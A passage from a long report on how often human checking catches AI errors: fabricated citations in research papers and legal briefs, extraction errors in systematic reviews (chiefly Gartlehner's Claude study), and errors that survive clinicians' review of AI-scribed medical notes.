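| Placeholder | 2 | Text that nobody has filled in |
| Plausible invented title | 1 | A title that suits the field but belongs to no paper |

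One placeholder citation listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", an error that anyone could spot without searching a database. The reviewers either didn't read that line or didn't think it was worth mentioning.

Ansari sorted the citations alone, and his procedure gave each one both a primary and a secondary type of fault. This nearly guaranteed the finding he emphasizes, that all 100 citations combined several faults. A hijacked identifier was the main fault in four citations and a secondary fault in another 29. About a third of the sample could therefore have reassured a reviewer who clicked the link, saw a real paper and checked no further.

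The same thing happens when researchers ask a model for references directly. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote literature reviews with 176 citations, of which 35 were fabricated. It supplied a DOI, the standard permanent identifier for an article, for 33 of the fabricated citations. Twelve of those DOIs did not work, and 21 led to real articles on something else. A reviewer who only tested whether the links opened would have caught 12 of the 33, or 36 percent, but could have caught all of them by spending a few more seconds on each to compare the title on the page with the title in the citation.

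A search by title can also miss a fabricated citation. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there that they could not link to any real publication. If two authors cite the same invented article, a third who looks it up may find what appears to be a record of it. To confirm that an article exists, a checker has to find the article itself, or at least the publisher's page for it.

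The audits mostly measure what experts miss when they read a reference list without opening the sources, and reviewers at NeurIPS may not have read the list at all. The audits don't show that existence checks fail, because peer review rarely includes them. At a minute per reference, looking up 51 references would take a reviewer most of an hour, on top of assessing the science. Spokespeople for all five publishers in *Nature*'s sample said that they check references during screening and editing, yet the journalists found more than five publications from each publisher with references they couldn't validate.

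### Lawyers who checked something else

Court cases can show more about the checks, because judges make lawyers explain what they did. In *Whiting* and the Kansas case, lawyers signed briefs that they had not checked or could not show they had checked. Other lawyers did check, but their filings still contained errors.

In 2025 the law firm Latham & Watkins was defending Claude's maker, Anthropic, against music publishers who accused the company of misusing song lyrics. The firm filed testimony by Olivia Chen, an Anthropic data scientist, with a footnote citing an *American Statistician* article on sampling. The article was real, and a Latham associate had found it through Google. Ivana Dukanovic, one of the lawyers, had then given Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation.

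The citation had the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (2025), from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, shows both versions. The footnote credited Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel with "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data". The article at the link is "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events", by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke.

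The Latham team had checked this footnote by clicking on the link, reviewing the article, confirming that it supported Chen's point and correcting the volume and page numbers, according to Dukanovic (2025) in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*. They didn't notice that no article existed with the cited title and authors. They also missed a wrong title and a wrong organisation name in two other citations that Claude had formatted. Dukanovic had reason to present her own firm's mistake favourably, but she made the statement under penalty of perjury and attached the article.

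The team did the slow check of whether the source supported the claim but skipped the quick comparison of names. The substance was correct, but the publishers' lawyers accused Chen of citing an invented source. In *Lawyer admits 'embarrassing' mistake after Anthropic's Claude made up a source*, Dyos (2025) reports that the magistrate judge called the matter "a very serious and grave issue" before hearing Latham's explanation.

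A lawyer named Greaves made a similar choice in a case about the Trump administration's mass layoffs. He told the court that he had reviewed the cited cases generally to confirm they applied, but "did not double check the quotations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case*. Some of the quotations did not exist. Searching a judgment for a quoted sentence takes a few seconds and no legal skill. Perhaps a busy lawyer skips this step because it doesn't feel like legal work, as checking a case's relevance does, and seems like something the computer has already done.

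### Text that changed after the check

In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a personal injury case in Louisiana, the plaintiff's lawyer, Wilkins, had Claude write a brief. A human law clerk reviewed the draft and found fabricated quotations. Wilkins then asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reading it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

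Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotations in the filed brief that either did not appear in the decisions or misrepresented them. He fined Wilkins $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. He called such blind trust in Claude to fix the brief "difficult to fathom," as quoted in *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors.

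The clerk reviewed an old draft, and Wilkins filed a different version that nobody had reviewed. Finding an error in a draft doesn't show that the revised version is correct.

Something similar may have happened in the *International Dental Journal*. In early 2026, Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, learned that an article there cited a garbled version of his preprint. Brett Duane, one of the authors, told *Nature* that ChatGPT had helped find references, "which were all independently reviewed and verified", and that the citation of Cabanac came from an AI suggestion that had slipped in during drafting. Both statements could be true if the authors verified a list of references and one that was not on the list was added to the manuscript later. The journal corrected the article in March.

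In a letter quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a federal judge explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft an order of July 2025. Every draft in his chambers normally goes through several levels of review, including cite-checking tools, but someone put this one on the public docket before any of that review. The case is evidence against a claim that every order gets reviewed, but it doesn't show how good the review is when it happens.

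### Rules and other people's signatures

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known law firms in New York, had strict rules about AI when it submitted an error-filled bankruptcy motion in April 2026. Its lawyers must complete two training modules before using generative AI. The training tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the office manual requires them to check all AI output independently. In the firm's letter to the judge, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), the partner Andrew Dietderich admitted that the people who prepared the motion had not followed those rules.

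Reviewers following the firm's separate procedure for checking legal citations also missed the AI's errors, which another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed out. Dietderich's letter doesn't describe how these reviewers worked, so readers can't tell from it whether they opened the cases.

A schedule of corrections attached to the letter has 21 entries for the motion. One changes the volume, pages and year given for *In re Soundview Elite*, and another changes the wording attributed to that case. The schedule has another 21 entries for five other filings in the same matter, and the firm blames those mistakes on ordinary human error. Many of them are trivial, such as a reference to the wrong paragraph, but one entry corrects the titles of reports by the United Nations and Amnesty International. A reader couldn't tell from the error alone whether a person or a chatbot had made it, and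 the firm's review seems to have missed both kinds.

Sometimes several people sign a document and each relies on the others. *Campos v. Munoz* was a California dispute over Kyra, an elderly Labrador. The Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog* reports that Munoz's lawyer, Roxanne Chung Bonar, cited two cases to oppose visits by her client's former partner. The citation for the first, *Marriage of Twigg*, belonged to a criminal case. The second, *Marriage of Teegarden*, was real, but it dated from 1986, not 1995, and had nothing to do with pets.

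The opposing lawyer did not object. He then drafted a proposed order that cited both cases, although the order went against his own client, and the judge signed it. Anyone who had looked up either citation would have seen the problem. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes the appeal court's explanation that the judge approved the order as conforming to the earlier oral ruling. The judge was therefore confirming that the order matched the ruling, not that the cases existed.

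The appeal court fined Bonar $5,000. It refused to decide the appeal in the other side's favour because that side's lawyers had not checked Bonar's citations either. It is not entirely clear that AI produced the false citations. *Twigg* came from an article on Reddit that a friend had sent to Munoz, and Bonar conceded only that fictitious citations "may have" come from her use of AI tools. The case is much clearer evidence about review, because two lawyers and a judge had a chance to look up the cases, and the false citations still became part of a court order.

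Checking can easily fail when lawyers sign work that others wrote. The Straits Times reports that Judge Sharion Aycock sanctioned lawyers on both sides of a Mississippi case for AI-assisted briefs that cited non-existent cases. She fined four lawyers $8,000 in total, barred two from her district's court for two years, and warned against "serving as a rubberstamp when acting as local counsel".

### Why the number of court cases is not an error rate

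Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a database of court documents that contain AI hallucinations. It held 1,174 cases in March 2026, when the Los Angeles Times reported on it, and 1,600 from 35 countries by June, according to The Straits Times. The United States accounted for 1,116 of the June total, followed by Canada with 173.

Charlotin can't calculate an error rate from these numbers because nobody counts how many filings lawyers draft with AI. He can't calculate a detection rate either, because the fabrications that lawyers remove before filing leave no public trace. Even if the database included every filing that contained fabrications, its 1,600 entries could be what remained of 160,000 affected drafts after lawyers cleaned up 99 percent of them, or of 3,200 after they cleaned up half.

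Charlotin's collection also misses fabrications that nobody noticed. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who follows these cases, guesses that there may be thousands. Contributors send in many of the entries, so the total depends partly on how hard people are looking. The data show an eightfold rise in a year, which could reflect more use of AI, more searching by opponents and judges, or both. The collection does show that unverified citations keep reaching courts, years after the first sanctions made the news.

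### Real cases that don't say what the brief says

Looking up every case name would have exposed *Twigg*, but it would have helped much less with the brief in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). The court sanctioned Rudy Renfer, a former government lawyer, for fabricated quotations and misstatements of what courts had held. He had drafted the brief with generative AI and had not verified it. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) fined another lawyer, Heather Hersh, $2,500 over a reply brief whose faults included claims that the case law did not support.

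A text search of the judgment will expose an invented quotation. A misstated holding is harder to find and to correct, because the reviewer has to read enough of the judgment to know what the court decided. A lawyer who finds that a quotation is fake can delete the quotation marks and keep the sentence, which then looks like a paraphrase. If the court never held what the sentence says, the brief is still wrong, and the next reviewer has no quotation to search for.

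Scientific papers have the same problem. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the fabricated references Topaz found the "tip of the iceberg" in an interview with Retraction Watch. He considers AI-generated citations of real work that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete a bigger problem, and says researchers are far from being able to detect them. Zhao and colleagues also describe real citations attached to claims they don't support as more common than invented titles, though their audit didn't count them. This view is plausible, but nobody has yet measured this kind of error across millions of papers, because a title search can't find it.

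Human authors were misusing sources long before chatbots, but AI increases the amount of reading a reviewer must do for a thorough check. An author who accepted fifty citations from a model may know no more about those articles than the reviewer does, so the reviewer can't rely on asking the author about them, as they could if the author had read them.

Topaz, Zhao and GPTZero all looked for citations with wrong details or to works that could not be found. A paper that correctly cites fifty real articles but misdescribes what ten of them say would pass all three audits. To find all ten, a checker would have to open all fifty articles, which would take more than eight hours at ten minutes each.

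## Does checking remove wrong figures?

A wrong figure is usually harder to detect than an invented court case, which a reviewer can expose by searching for it and finding nothing. If a report puts a market's growth at 14 percent when the figure in the source is 11, a search for "14" may well succeed, because the source lists 14 percent as the growth of a neighbouring market, or of the same market a year earlier. To catch the error, the reviewer has to find the right table, row and column, and check that the unit and date match.

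*Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024) gives two examples from tables of medical data that people had filled in by hand. In one, a person entered a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 11.1. The other was the share of women in a placebo group, which was either 39.6 or 60.4 percent. These figures add up to 100, so one is presumably the share of men.

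Some figures don't appear in the source because the model calculated them. A later version of *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025) includes a table in which Claude reported 17 women, or 40.5 percent, in one group of a drug trial. Claude got 17 by subtracting the number of men from the group size given in the trial's article. A reviewer who searches the article for "17" will find either nothing or an unrelated 17, so they have to redo the subtraction to confirm the entry.

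### A study in which people verified every entry

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025) compared human-verified AI work with human-only work in six ongoing systematic reviews. A systematic review gathers the studies on a question and combines their results. Reviewers first copy details such as patient numbers, doses and outcomes from each study into a table, a step called data extraction. The six reviews covered 63 studies and 9,341 data elements, which are roughly the cells of the table.

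Two teams filled in the same tables separately. In the human-only team, one person extracted the data and a second person checked them for completeness and accuracy. In the other team, Claude extracted the data and a person checked them. Adjudicators who did not know which team had produced which table then compared the two. Where the tables differed, the adjudicators checked the journal articles to see which was right.

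The breakdown by type of error and the times in the table come from Gartlehner's 2025 talk.

| | Claude, verified by a person | Person, verified by a second person |
|---|---|---|
| Elements wrong | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data put in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

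Both teams had people check everything that was extracted. The team using Claude still had errors in about 840 of the 9,341 elements. About 230 of these, or nearly four per study, were major errors, which could lead to false conclusions if nobody corrected them. The human-only team's table was slightly worse, with about 1,030 errors, and took a median of 41 minutes longer per study.

The verified AI tables had fewer errors mainly because they had fewer gaps. Misplaced, miscalculated and fabricated data together made up 3.3 percent of elements for both teams. The human-only error total includes another 1.2 percentage points that the breakdown doesn't assign to any type, so the two rates may not have been exactly equal. On this evidence, using Claude with a human check didn't change the number of wrong entries much.

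About 75 fabricated entries remained in Claude's work after checking. These are hallucinations in the strictest sense, so this is a problem for a firm that promises to remove hallucinations by verifying everything. The human-only tables also contained about 47 fabricated entries, so a made-up number in a table doesn't prove that AI wrote it.

Missed data were the most common error in both teams, and the way people prompt the model may make them hard to catch. Gartlehner advises telling the model to write "not reported" when it can't find an item. A reviewer can check "42 patients" by finding one sentence, but checking "not reported" means reading the whole article. The reviewer does at least know which item to look for, which isn't the case when a clinical note leaves out a symptom.

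*ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports that 5.2 percent of the model's answers were completely false, and that false answers were more frequent for items the source article did not report.

Gartlehner and colleagues also report a positive predictive value of 99.2 percent for the verified AI tables, even though at least 3.3 percent of elements contained something wrong. A number from the wrong row apparently counts as a failure to extract the right one, which lowers sensitivity (89.4 percent) rather than positive predictive value. A firm could easily present such a figure, wrongly, as "99 percent of our numbers are right".

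### How firm the comparison is

The 95 percent confidence intervals for the two error rates, 8.4 to 9.6 percent and 10.4 to 11.7 percent, don't overlap. But they are about as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 elements were independent. One review supplied 3,265 elements from only seven studies, and someone who misunderstands a column can fill it in wrongly for every study, so the true uncertainty is larger. For major errors, the intervals overlap even without accounting for this.

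In Gartlehner's preliminary results from two of the six reviews, error rates differed more between reviews than between methods. For a review on preventing mental disorders in children, 5.5 percent of elements were wrong in the verified AI tables and 6.5 percent in the human-only tables. For a review on bereavement care, the rates were 13.6 and 15.4 percent. Time savings also varied between reviews. In a review of nerve blocks for pain after heart and chest surgery, the team using Claude took 85 minutes per study, while the human-only team took 60.

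A more basic limit is that the reference answers could contain errors that both teams made. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, the preprint of the study, calls these answers "enhanced human data extraction". They were the human team's answers, which adjudicators corrected where the two teams disagreed and the human team was wrong. The teams agreed on 77.2 percent of elements. If both had copied the same wrong number, there would have been no disagreement for an adjudicator to check against the article, and the number would have counted as correct.

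Nobody knows how many errors the teams shared. If they shared an error in one percent of the elements on which they agreed, the true error rates would be about 9.8 and 11.8 percent. Shared errors raise both rates by the same amount, so they don't change the difference between the teams, but they make 9.0 percent closer to a minimum than to a full count.

In some disagreements, neither team was wrong. The teams disagreed on 22.8 percent of elements, but their error rates add up to only 20.0 percent, so on at least 2.8 percent (about 260 elements) neither team can have been wrong. Gartlehner mentions a case in which one group extracted the results for all patients as originally assigned, while the other extracted the results for those who had followed the trial's protocol. Both numbers were in the article. When an instruction is as vague as "extract the main result", a checker has no basis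 for calling either number an error.

The study also can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because its results don't include the error rate of Claude's tables before the human check. The people checking removed half of the errors if Claude got 18 percent of elements wrong, but only a quarter if it got 12 percent wrong. In an earlier pilot, Claude alone got only 3.7 percent of 160 elements wrong, a lower error rate than that of the verified tables. But the pilot used ten well-reported drug trials and 16 carefully defined items, and the real reviews were harder, so the difference is not good evidence that checking made the tables worse.

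Four weeks after the pilot, the researchers ran the same prompts on the same articles. The error rate was about the same, at 3.1 percent, but only one error was in the same place as before. Knowing where the pilot errors were would therefore have barely helped a reviewer find the new ones.

### What newer models get wrong

The main study used Claude 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, all of which are now old. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a protocol, posted in June, for repeating the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 trials in children. It has no results yet. Its adjudicator won't check elements on which the two teams agree, so, like the main study, it will miss errors that both teams share. *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is also a plan,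 for a randomised trial in which the same person runs the AI extraction and verifies it.

Until such results are available, most evidence on recent models comes from tests without a human check. Those tests can show how many errors a reviewer is likely to face, and what kinds, but not how many the reviewer will catch.

Copying a number from a clean table is now the easy part of data extraction. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), six models, among them GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, extracted results from ten computer science papers. The paper reports strong agreement on the numbers, but the models struggled to decide which rows of a table described a method worth including and which described a mere variant. Even older models could copy well from text that researchers had selected for them. In *Performance of two large language models for data extraction in evidence synthesis*,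 Claude 2 extracted 98.7 percent of items correctly from such text, and GPT-4 extracted 100 percent.

Finding the right cell in a complicated table is harder. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes a cancer trial whose results were split into 12 subgroups. A model that extracted the table in one pass made at least one error in eight of the rows and left out two. The same model recovered the whole table when the developers had it propose values and then reread the source to correct them. *EviStreams* (2026) reports similar faults in long tables, including lost columns and values placed in the wrong row. A value shifted down one row is still a real number from the right table with the right unit, so only a check against the row label can catch the error.

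AI also has trouble reading graphs. In *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro extracted data from 30 materials science papers, and its weaker results came mainly from papers where it had to read values off figures. Cost data may be harder still. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, an average of 25 percent of extracted cost items were incorrect, and the AI made at least one error in every study.

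The good results on copying don't hold everywhere either. *Video-Based Markerless Motion Capture for Clinical and Rehabilitation Biomechanics* (2026), a review of camera systems that track how patients move, used Claude Opus 4.7 to extract data from text, tables, figures and scanned documents. The authors then corrected 385 cells, mostly for miscopied numbers or values assigned to the wrong joint or plane of movement. In two cases a model had reported a number that the source paper was quoting from another study. The review doesn't measure how many errors remained after the corrections.

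### Rereading a figure or entering it twice

Data entry workers have long had an alternative to rereading, which is to enter everything twice and compare the two versions. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to three methods of entering data from 30 paper sheets. One group typed the data once. The second typed it once and then checked the entries by eye against the sheets. The third typed it twice and used software to flag mismatches. In Barchard's experiments with this design, double entry was significantly more accurate than visual checking.

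The standard deviation of 11.1 shows why. Suppose it was first entered as 1.1. Someone rereading that entry against the source already has 1.1 in mind and has to notice the extra digit. Someone who enters the figure without seeing the first entry will probably type 11.1, and the software will then flag the mismatch without anyone having to notice it.

If a table of 1,000 figures contains 20 errors, a reader who catches three quarters of them, about the rate lay readers achieved with the full article in the CSIRO experiment, leaves five. If a second person instead enters the table again and also makes 20 errors at random, the chance that both entries are wrong on a given figure is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. That is an average of 0.4 figures in the table, and the two wrong entries may still differ from each other. Comparing the two versions flags about 40 figures, which somebody has to look up.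 If they resolve every mismatch correctly, almost no errors remain.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that errors are random. If a footnote is misleading, both people may misread it in the same way and enter the same wrong number, which the comparison won't catch. In this example, if more than a quarter of the errors are shared, entering the data twice is no longer better than rereading it.

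Older research on systematic reviews suggests that two people extracting the same data often make the same errors or resolve mismatches carelessly. Gartlehner gives error ranges from several studies: 34 to 36 percent when one person extracts the data, 16 to 24 percent when a second person verifies the extraction, and 14 to 16 percent when two people extract independently. Independent extraction has the lowest error rates, but its advantage is much smaller than would be expected if shared errors and careless resolution were rare.

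*Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024), a randomised trial with 100 postgraduate students, was more discouraging. The students extracted data from published trials of drugs and of other treatments, and made at least one error on 65 percent of the drug trials and 60 percent of the others. After double-checking, 45 and 40 percent still had errors, which is a poor basis for a medical conclusion. The students may have fixed more than a third of the individual errors, because a study counts as wrong until every error in it is fixed.

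Comparing two AI models' outputs takes less work than double entry, but it can miss many errors because models seem to share them. In the motion-capture review, Google's Gemini extracted the table again after Claude, and the two disagreed 156 times. The reviewers corrected 385 cells, including some where both models had made the same error, which came to light only when someone opened the source. Unless single disagreements often covered several cells, at least 229 of the corrections, or 59 percent, were in places where the models agreed.

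*EviSearch* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its developers had two AI agents extract 133 items from each of a set of prostate cancer trials. The better agent scored 92.3 percent. Always picking the better of the two answers would have raised the score to only 93.2 percent, so a person who settles disagreements by choosing one agent's answer can't beat that. Claude Opus 5 did the scoring, so the exact figures depend on another model's judgement.

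A person and a model probably make less similar mistakes than two models do. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues propose in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* that one person and one AI tool extract the data separately and that a second person reconcile the results. In the stricter procedure of *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, two people extracted the data independently and compared their table with the output of Claude Sonnet 4.5 only after they had finished. This keeps the model's answers from influencing theirs but gives up the time that AI would have saved on the first extraction.

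In Gartlehner and colleagues' study, a person had already checked Claude's tables. A second team then filled in the same cells without seeing Claude's answers, and comparing the two sets exposed roughly 840 remaining errors. The adjudicators had to resolve about 2,130 disagreements instead of rereading all 9,341 elements.

### Figures that someone has calculated

Having two people enter the same number won't catch a mistake in the formula that uses it. Raymond Panko, who studied spreadsheet errors at the University of Hawaii, planted errors in a spreadsheet and asked people to inspect it. People working alone missed a substantial share of the errors, and groups of three did better but still missed some. These inspectors could see every formula, whereas someone reviewing an AI-written report often sees only the result.

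One of the first public failures of human review of AI text involved calculated figures. In January 2023, it emerged that the technology site CNET had been publishing personal finance articles drafted by an AI tool. CNET said its editors had reviewed them. One article stated that a saver who deposits $10,000 at 3 percent interest will earn $10,300 in the first year. The saver would actually earn $300, bringing the balance to $10,300. After critics pointed out mistakes, CNET rechecked the articles and corrected many of them.

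An editor who multiplied 10,000 by 1.03 would have got 10,300 and might have approved the sentence, because the mistake was in the word "earn" rather than the number. Recomputing a figure is useful only if the reviewer first works out what the sentence claims. CNET's second review, by people who now expected errors, found many that the first had missed.

Software can do part of the recomputation. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a system in which two models pick out the numerical statements in a scientific paper and ordinary code then tests them. For example, the code checks whether a row adds up to its printed total, whether percentages sum to 100 when they should, and whether the abstract and main text give the same number. Code tests the four hundredth row as reliably as the first. But these tests only compare the figures in a document with one another, so a table copied in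 full from last year's annual report would pass them all.

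## Which errors remain in medical notes that clinicians have reviewed?

Hospitals and clinics expect a clinician to review and sign every medical note, so medical records are a good place to look for errors that review misses. Ambient AI scribes now draft many notes by listening to the consultation, and the clinician edits the draft. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarises consultations does not count as a medical device because a clinician reviews the summaries, as Fox, Markham and colleagues explain in *One note in three* (2026).

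The errors that survive review are the ones still in the signed note. Many published figures on AI scribes, including those of Fox and colleagues, count errors in uncorrected drafts, so they don't measure how many errors reviewers miss.

### Errors that physicians noticed in drafts

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports that 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 clinic notes in July and August 2024. The physicians assessed 356 of the drafts for errors and found omissions in 64 (18 percent), hallucinations in 41 (11.5 percent) and accidental inclusions in 33 (9.3 percent). Accidental inclusions were things that came up during the visit but were recorded incorrectly or attributed to the wrong person by the scribe.

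The physicians also rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Taylor describes 337 of the 356 drafts (94.7 percent) as free of significant errors, meaning they had no error rated 4 or 5. That cut-off is generous, because errors rated 3 included a false statement that a patient was on methadone and a history of osteoporosis with no evidence behind it. The physicians had no concerns about 242 drafts (68 percent).

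Each physician assessed drafts of their own visits, usually on the same day, and nobody compared the drafts with a recording. The pilot's figures therefore leave out any errors the physicians missed, which are the kind that end up in signed notes. The physicians had also been asked to look for errors, so they may have caught more than they would in routine work.

Other studies have the same limitation. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, also relied on clinicians to audit their own notes. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47 percent of staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations, including drug allergies and blood pressures that nobody had discussed. Stanford University (2026) announced that AI-written hospital summaries were safe in a pilot, but the paper's title, as listed by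 epocrates, describes the safety outcomes as physician-reported.

Fox and colleagues could compare the drafts with transcripts. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes and collected 565 drafts. They used AI models to search the drafts for errors, then used two models to try to refute every important candidate and a third to settle disagreements. At least one error survived this process in 31.3 percent of the drafts. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which would have supplied names and dates. Excluding name and date errors, the figure was 24.8 percent. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

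The percentage depends heavily on how strict a definition of error the reviewing models used. When applied to a fifth of the drafts, the strict procedure found errors in 27.8 percent of them. Fox and colleagues then told one of the models to count anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. That raised the share to 96.5 percent. A clinic that claims its signed notes are free of errors would need to explain which standard it means.

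### What edits can and can't show

The company behind the UC Davis scribe measured what share of the words physicians changed. The median was 9 percent across the 960 notes with individual data, and physicians left 143 of them (14.9 percent) unedited. Editing varied widely, with one physician changing an average of 1.9 percent of the words and another 69.3 percent.

Physicians may have read the 143 unedited notes carefully and found them correct, or signed them without opening them. The word counts fit either explanation. Physicians had no concerns about 68 percent of the drafts they assessed, so there were easily enough good drafts to account for all the unedited ones. But if physicians left drafts alone regardless of their content, and the assessed drafts were typical, about 46 of the 143 would have contained an error of some kind and about eight a potentially serious one.

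Heavy editing is not a reliable sign of errors either. The ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4 percent of the words in their notes, yet they found nothing wrong with any of the 26 drafts they assessed. They were probably rewriting correct drafts to suit their own style, although only three specialists took part, and the notes measured for editing may not overlap with the drafts assessed for errors.

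Clinicians also correct facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Of 713 edited passages, 40.0 percent involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3 percent symptoms, 27.3 percent medication and 25.9 percent diagnoses; some passages fell into more than one category. In one example, a clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", a plausible twice-daily dose of an epilepsy drug. Clinicians toned down overconfident drafts too. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), their rewording added expressions of doubt more often than it removed them.

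Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited. They compared each draft with the final note, not with the consultation, so they could not detect errors that appeared in both versions.

Frequent edits do not guarantee a better note. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians reviewed the notes of an AI system that had interviewed patients in simulated consultations. They edited the notes often, in many cases to shorten them. An independent panel found that the edits brought no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care, including how well the proposed diagnoses and treatment plans suited the patient.

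### Dictated notes, from the recording to the signature

Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, counted errors in notes produced with an older technology, speech recognition. In 2016, physicians at two US health organisations dictated notes to the software, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The researchers made careful transcripts of the recordings for 217 notes and compared each version with them, including the signed one. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note.

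| | Speech-recognition text | After the transcriptionist | Signed by the physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 138 (63.6%) | 32 (14.7%) | 17 (7.8%) |

*For the record*, a 2026 review of ambient scribes, cites the fall from 63.6 to 7.8 percent in the share of notes with a significant error as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. It does, but most of the fall came from the transcriptionists' review. The number of notes with a significant error fell by 106 before the physician saw the text and by another 15 afterwards. A clinician who uses an AI scribe usually gets a draft that no transcriptionist has checked.

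The physicians reduced the total number of errors by 29 percent and the number of significant errors by about half, from 41 to 21. These are net figures, since a physician can add errors while removing others, but they approximate the share of errors physicians catch when signing notes in ordinary practice. Because there were only 41 significant errors, the true share of significant errors removed could be anywhere from about a third to almost two thirds.

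Some kinds of error fell much more than others between the transcriptionist's version and the signed note. The rows below overlap because Zhou and colleagues classified each error by both form and subject.

| Kind of error | After the transcriptionist | In the signed note | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words unrelated to what the physician said | 31 | 12 | 61% |
| Medication names and doses | 15 | 6 | 60% |
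| Missing words | 174 | 133 | 24% |
| Added words | 99 | 81 | 18% |
| Wrong numbers | 12 | 10 | 17% |
| Physical examination | 15 | 15 | 0% |

Most of these counts are small, and the zero for physical examinations may be partly chance, but the pattern makes sense. Unrelated words often don't fit the sentence around them, and physicians know that medication matters. A missing word usually leaves a sentence that still reads normally. One physician dictated an order for the opioid oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back, which left an ordinary-looking instruction to take an opioid around the clock.

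Some physicians even missed gaps that the transcriptionist had marked for them. Where a recording was unintelligible, transcriptionists typed a blank between question marks. Sixteen signed notes (7.4 percent) still contained such marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Zhou and colleagues suspected that some clinicians don't review their notes thoroughly, if at all.

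The signed notes probably contained somewhat more errors than the table lists. When two annotators marked up the same 33 notes, each missed about 22 percent of the errors the other found, although most of the errors that only one of them found were trivial. The study also treated the dictation as correct, so it would not have counted an error if a physician dictated the wrong leg. However, the team had previously found 0.45 errors per 100 words in typed notes, so the signed dictated notes weren't obviously worse than typed ones.

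Omissions are harder to catch in a note written by an AI scribe than in a dictated one. A physician who dictates has already decided what belongs in the note and only has to check that it is there. An AI scribe selects the content itself, so the physician has to notice what it left out.

### Hospital summaries after three minutes of editing

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, studied text that people had already edited. They took 100 admissions to NYU Langone hospitals in December 2023 and had an AI tool summarise each stay. Ten residents (doctors in specialty training) then edited both the AI's summary and the one the hospital's clinicians had written, without knowing which was which. The residents had ten minutes with the patient's record and three minutes to edit each summary.

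Eight attending physicians (fully qualified specialists) compared pairs of edited summaries, one written by a physician and one by AI. Two of them reviewed each pair, for a total of 200 comparisons. They judged the physician-written summary freer of confabulations (hallucinations or other erroneous entries) in 52 comparisons (26 percent) and the AI summary freer in 19 (9.5 percent), and saw no difference in the other 129. The difference was slight in 43 of the 52 comparisons that favoured the physician-written summary.

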